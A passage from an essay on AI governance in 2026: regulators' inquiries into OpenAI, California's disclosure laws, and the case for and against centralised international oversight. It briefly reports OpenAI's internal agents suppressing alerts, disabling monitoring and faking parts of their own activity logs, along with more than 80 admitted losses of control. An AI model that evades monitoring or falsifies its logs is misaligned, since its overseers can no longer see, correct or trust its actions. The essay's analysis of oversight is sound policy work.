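Most of the government inquiries to OpenAI covered similar questions. California issued subpoenas, and members of Congress demanded records. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a further request from a group of state attorneys general. California complains that it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

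Several bodies tried to deal with this problem at once, unlike in Flint, but as in Flint, they depended for information on the organisation they were investigating. Hugging Face was the exception because it had its own records and could protect its own systems. The duplication still had some value, since the admission about 80 losses of control came from an office with subpoena power, which METR lacked.

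No regulator is known to have corrected a problem before it caused harm. The most promising early warning in SB 53 was a requirement that companies send the state a summary every three months of any catastrophic risks from internal use of their models (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #63*). These summaries are confidential. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all.

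State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Annual audits might have led someone to ask how OpenAI monitored its tests, but they might also have missed a software flaw that nobody knew about. An annual audit would also provide little information about a model built months later.

California corrected its rules fairly quickly after the event. In September, it passed laws to approve independent verifiers and create a register of AI auditors, though the ban on unregistered auditors starts only in 2029. Newsom also told state agencies to draft safety rules that revived the kill switch he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The wider problem remained in October, when OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

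### What the first reports will and won't reveal

California must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents that companies report (Mayer Brown, 2025). The first is due in 2027. If it shows few incidents, readers will not know whether AI development was safe, companies failed to report, or the definition excluded most incidents. A useful check would be for the state to say how many of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted met its reporting threshold.

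Other basic facts are still missing because New York's law has not taken effect, no court has ruled on the November lawsuit, and the Commission has had its full powers for only four months. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is plausible, but it is unclear whether disclosure changes what companies do, since a company could publish an excellent safety plan and ignore it.

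Researchers cannot easily compare accident rates between states that regulate the same companies, but for each serious incident they could compare when each regulator found out, who told it, and whether it could have acted sooner. The system would be working better if regulators began to hear of dangerous tests before the companies affected by them did.

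## One international AI authority or several

California, New York and the European Union can regulate companies that do business there, but a dangerous AI model could cause damage anywhere, whoever built it. No international institution has overall responsibility for preventing such damage. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cited an inventory of 166 AI initiatives by international organisations from 2015 to 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. They found no core regulator.

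### Lessons from trade, climate and landmines

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other treaties to compare one umbrella institution for AI with a set of separate ones. They called any such set "fragmentation", whether or not its members coordinate, so their term includes polycentric systems.

| Consideration | What it favours | Historical case |
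|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Negotiators have kept trade measures out of environmental treaties for fear of conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements strain the budgets and staff of poorer countries |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | In 1947, 19 countries agreed tariff cuts in 8 months. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months |
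| Strict rules or wide membership | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved intellectual property talks to the WTO, while campaigners moved landmine talks to a new forum |
| Coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades |

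Without a central authority, international treaties can work against each other. From 1987 the ozone treaty encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Nobody had the authority to make the ozone and climate treaties consistent, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction.

However, a central body takes a long time to create. The Kyoto Protocol needed three years of negotiation and another eight to enter into force. The comparison of trade rounds exaggerates how much a large membership slows negotiations, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property. Once a body exists, it may be hard to change. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s. Lobbyists can also focus their efforts on a single institution, and critics accused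 the World Health Organization of letting companies influence its response to the 2009 flu pandemic. But if there are several institutions, a rich company can send people to all of them, which small campaign groups cannot afford to do.

Cihon and colleagues argued that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. That is more likely when the parts share a weakness, as in the Flint water crisis, where several overseers relied on the same flawed tests.

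Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the desired result. It usually helps powerful countries, as when they moved intellectual property to the WTO over the objections of developing countries. But it can also get around a deadlock. When talks on landmines stalled, campaigners and sympathetic governments started separate negotiations that produced the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the mines.

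Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a manageable set of related issues could help, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They advised governments to monitor whether existing bodies cooperate, fill gaps or contradict one another, and then to decide whether to centralise further.

The historical cases show what can happen, but not how often. The WTO is the main example of a powerful central body, but Cihon and colleagues acknowledged that its power may simply have reflected American support. In December 2019 its appeals body could no longer hear new cases because the United States had blocked new appointments to it.

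### The case for many forums and the case for a stronger centre

Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, defends distributed governance with an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). These bodies had similar goals but different methods. To make AI decisions transparent, for example, ASEAN wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local context. Turbov calls this "functional equivalence" and argues that governments can cooperate by checking whether each other's rules give similar protection, instead of requiring identical rules. Work can also continue in other forums when one is deadlocked.

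The documents are good evidence of what these organisations want, but not of whether anyone has successfully challenged an AI decision as a result. The organisations also did not reach their views entirely independently. Many governments belong to several of them, and Turbov notes that the G20 endorsed principles the OECD had already written. Their shared priorities include data protection and help for workers, but not limits on the most dangerous AI development.

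Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue for a stronger centre at the United Nations. They point out that 118 countries are outside existing international AI initiatives and more than 150 have no major AI computing hubs. Smaller groups such as the G7 can act faster, but only the UN includes nearly every government. They propose a "roadmap" with a common framework for testing frontier models, minimum disclosure rules, and a way for countries to recognise one another's regulations.

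Camelli and de Mooij also reject uniform regulation, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They differ most clearly over whether the most capable models need a common framework.

### The proposals in December 2026

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), 40 independent experts presented a scientific report there. The Dialogue meets for two days a year, receives no new money from the UN's regular budget and does not negotiate treaties.

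On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The Dialogue will meet only once before that deadline, in May 2027, so governments will have to negotiate the framework elsewhere.

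A smaller group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to develop common testing methods, publish non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have a way to shut their models down. But the signers agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help, and they left safety standards to national authorities. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and a French safety group said the declaration was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), Britain wants to take international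 AI standards in 2027 to the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has concentrated on American law. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. It also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

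OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability. They would loosen these limits as safety methods improved, and a company would have to demonstrate enough safeguards before going beyond each one. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the proposal amounted to having no limits.

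Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely word fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the logarithm of OpenAI's score as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

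Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that companies measure perplexity on their own private code, so their scores are not comparable. The measure also does not reflect later training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same score, but Anthropic's internal index rated their capabilities at 127 and 142.5. Kaplan warned that a limit on this score could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs and may be more dangerous.

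| Proposal | What it would make common | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres's framework | Basic safety measures, testing methods and openness about incidents | Not settled, though there would be independent oversight |
| Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap | A testing framework, minimum disclosure and recognition of other countries' rules | Governments that adopt it |
| Paris Call | Testing methods and incident alerts among its signers | National authorities, under their own laws |
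| Amodei's plan | Risk assessment, outside testing and power to block training within the United States | The US federal government |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | The level of capability that companies may reach | Not specified |

None of these proposals would create a world authority that licenses all AI. Governments can therefore choose separately which functions to centralise.

### Which functions to centralise

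Four questions help with this choice: can people undo a mistake, does one lapse harm everyone, are overseers likely to fail independently, and can others see how a policy worked and copy it? The answers in the table are judgements, because there is little direct evidence about most of these functions for AI.

| Function | Can people undo mistakes? | Does one lapse harm everyone? | Do overseers fail independently? | Can others observe and copy results? | Arrangement this favours |
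|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous development | Possibly not | Yes | Not if all use the same measure | Hardly, since success means that nothing happened | Common limits |
| Testing models | Not always after release | Yes, if a dangerous model passes | Only with separate data and methods | Partly | Several evaluators and a common minimum |
| Reporting incidents | Usually, with a late report | Yes, if a warning does not spread | Better if victims report as well as developers | Yes | Common definitions and several recipients |
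| Licensing | Refusals, but not always approvals | Yes, if a careless approval is valid everywhere | Only if companies cannot influence them all | Slowly | National licences and a common minimum |
| Research | Usually | Rarely, apart from dangerous experiments | Yes, with varied funders and methods | Yes | Many research groups |
| Local use | Often, but not all the harm | Rarely | Not if all rely on the same model | Yes | Local and national rules |

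**Setting limits.** Common limits make the most sense where everyone's safety depends on the most careless developer. Ideally, every major developer would accept them, but a partial agreement could still help. Suppose five companies each have a 2% yearly chance of causing a global disaster, for a total risk of about 10%. If four accept limits that cut their own risk to 0.2% each, the total falls to about 3%. But if the fifth speeds up to take advantage of their restraint, and its risk rises to 10%, the total becomes about 11%, slightly higher than with no agreement.

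An agreement therefore needs some way to influence companies that stay outside it, perhaps through control over computing power. Camelli and de Mooij cite an estimate that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. The two countries' governments could together control much of the world's capacity, but neither has signed the Paris Call.

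The limits also need to be based on a good measure. If Kaplan is right about perplexity, a limit based on it alone would lead every company that complied to make the same mistake. It would be safer to combine several measures and let independent researchers challenge them.

Evaluators who test AI models make mistakes, so it helps to have several, but the benefit depends heavily on how governments combine their judgements. For example, each evaluator might independently miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones.

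| Rule | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator decides | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block release | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must object to block release | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must object to block release | 48.8% | 0.1% |

The last row applies to a company that can choose among three evaluators and release its model once any of them approves. Nearly half of dangerous models would get through, compared with a fifth under a single evaluator. Several evaluators improve safety only if companies cannot ignore the ones that object. One objection could trigger a short delay and a joint review instead of a permanent ban, to avoid blocking too many safe models.

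As with the dam inspectors, extra evaluators help much less if they all make the same mistakes. Guterres, the signers of the Paris Call, and Camelli and de Mooij all want common testing methods, which make results easier to compare but may give every evaluator the same blind spot. A common framework should therefore set a minimum, and each evaluator should be free to add its own tests and keep them secret from developers. There should probably be a few well-funded evaluators rather than dozens, because Cihon and colleagues warned that separate bodies would compete for the same scarce experts.

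For incident reporting, a common definition matters more than a single office, because a definition as narrow as California's would have excluded the Hugging Face break-in no matter how many regulators used it. Countries could agree on a broad definition that includes near misses, then require developers to report incidents to both their national regulator and a shared international system. Some reports may be unnecessary, but these usually take little staff time, and a missing report could leave other companies exposed to the same fault.

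A regulator can withhold a licence to train or release a model until a company meets certain conditions. Wrongly refusing a licence usually causes a delay that the regulator can end later, but wrongly granting one can do lasting damage if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall all the copies.

A single world licensing body would stop companies from looking for the most lenient country. But it would have great power over them, and governments have interests of their own. GPD's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) describes how the US government cut ties with Anthropic and designated it a national security risk after the company refused to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A government that controlled every licence in the world could put far more pressure on a company. National licences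 with common minimum conditions would be safer, as long as each country could still refuse a model that another had approved.

Research suits many independent groups because most failed ideas do little harm and others can copy the successful ones. Some shared funding would still help prevent free-riding on safety tests that everyone can use. Participants at the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke also proposed regional pools of computer chips, which could let researchers in more countries take part. Experiments with very dangerous models would need to stay within the common limits.

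Turbov's argument for functional equivalence is most convincing for local uses of AI, because schools, hospitals and courts have different needs. A city can try an AI system in a few schools and stop if it works badly. But local harm can be serious. Tallberg and colleagues describe a Dutch algorithm that wrongly required tens of thousands of families to repay child benefits, pushing them into poverty. Giving the money back would not undo everything those families suffered. And if thousands of hospitals buy the same model, a single fault could affect them all, so they need a way to warn one another.

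### Lock-in, capture and delay

The best objection to common limits is that they could lock in a mistake, because a country that benefits from an outdated rule may be able to veto any change. An expiry date would force governments to reconsider, but if they could not agree on a replacement, the limit would disappear just when someone wanted to exceed it. When the danger may be irreversible, it would be better to keep the limit during a deadlock and let a technical committee update the measurements by majority vote.

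Such a committee could become a target for lobbying. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the AI industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A rule can be sensible even if its author would profit from it, but that potential profit is a good reason for people outside the leading companies to write the details. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued that competition among AI companies helps prevent a concentration of power. A central body controlling the most capable models could itself concentrate power.

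Separate bodies may be too slow or weak for a fast-moving danger. Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Voluntary restraint also puts companies at a real competitive disadvantage, as OpenAI's leaders said happened when the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. The same month, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead at full speed.

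Centralisation would not necessarily be faster, however. If an AI treaty took as long as the Kyoto Protocol, negotiations that began now would produce binding rules in about 2037. A few countries with most of the computing power could act sooner and admit others later. Their agreement would have less legitimacy than a UN one, and poorer countries would have good reason to object if they later had to follow rules they had no part in writing.

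### How far evidence from rivers and reefs carries over

The water and reef cases are most useful for understanding how organisations behave. Officials deferred to one another in Flint, and AI regulators could easily do the same. Around Los Angeles, pumpers kept the data from their wells private until state engineers measured the basin, much as AI companies now keep many of their test results private. The pumpers also needed a court to bind Hawthorne, but no court could bind the United States and China to a limit on AI.

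Other lessons are less likely to transfer to AI. A district can cover a whole groundwater basin because the basin has a physical boundary, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can run it on suitable computers almost anywhere. West Basin's pumpers also had time to learn, because their case lasted about 18 years and the damage spread gradually. Governments might not get a second attempt with a dangerous AI system. Engineers could trust a gauge lowered into a well, whereas OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

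AI should be easier to govern in one respect. Only a few companies build frontier models, while the Central Basin lawsuit named 700 parties. Small groups find it easier to negotiate and check on one another. That advantage may not last if powerful models keep getting cheaper to build.

Climate policy is a closer comparison for limits on AI than rivers or reefs are, because harm crosses every border and no one can enforce national pledges. But emissions accumulate over decades, and governments can measure them much more easily than the risk from a new model. Evidence from managing rivers and reefs is therefore more relevant to local use and research, where people can try something, observe the result and adjust. For the most serious risks, regulators would have to learn mostly from near misses, so they would need companies to report them.
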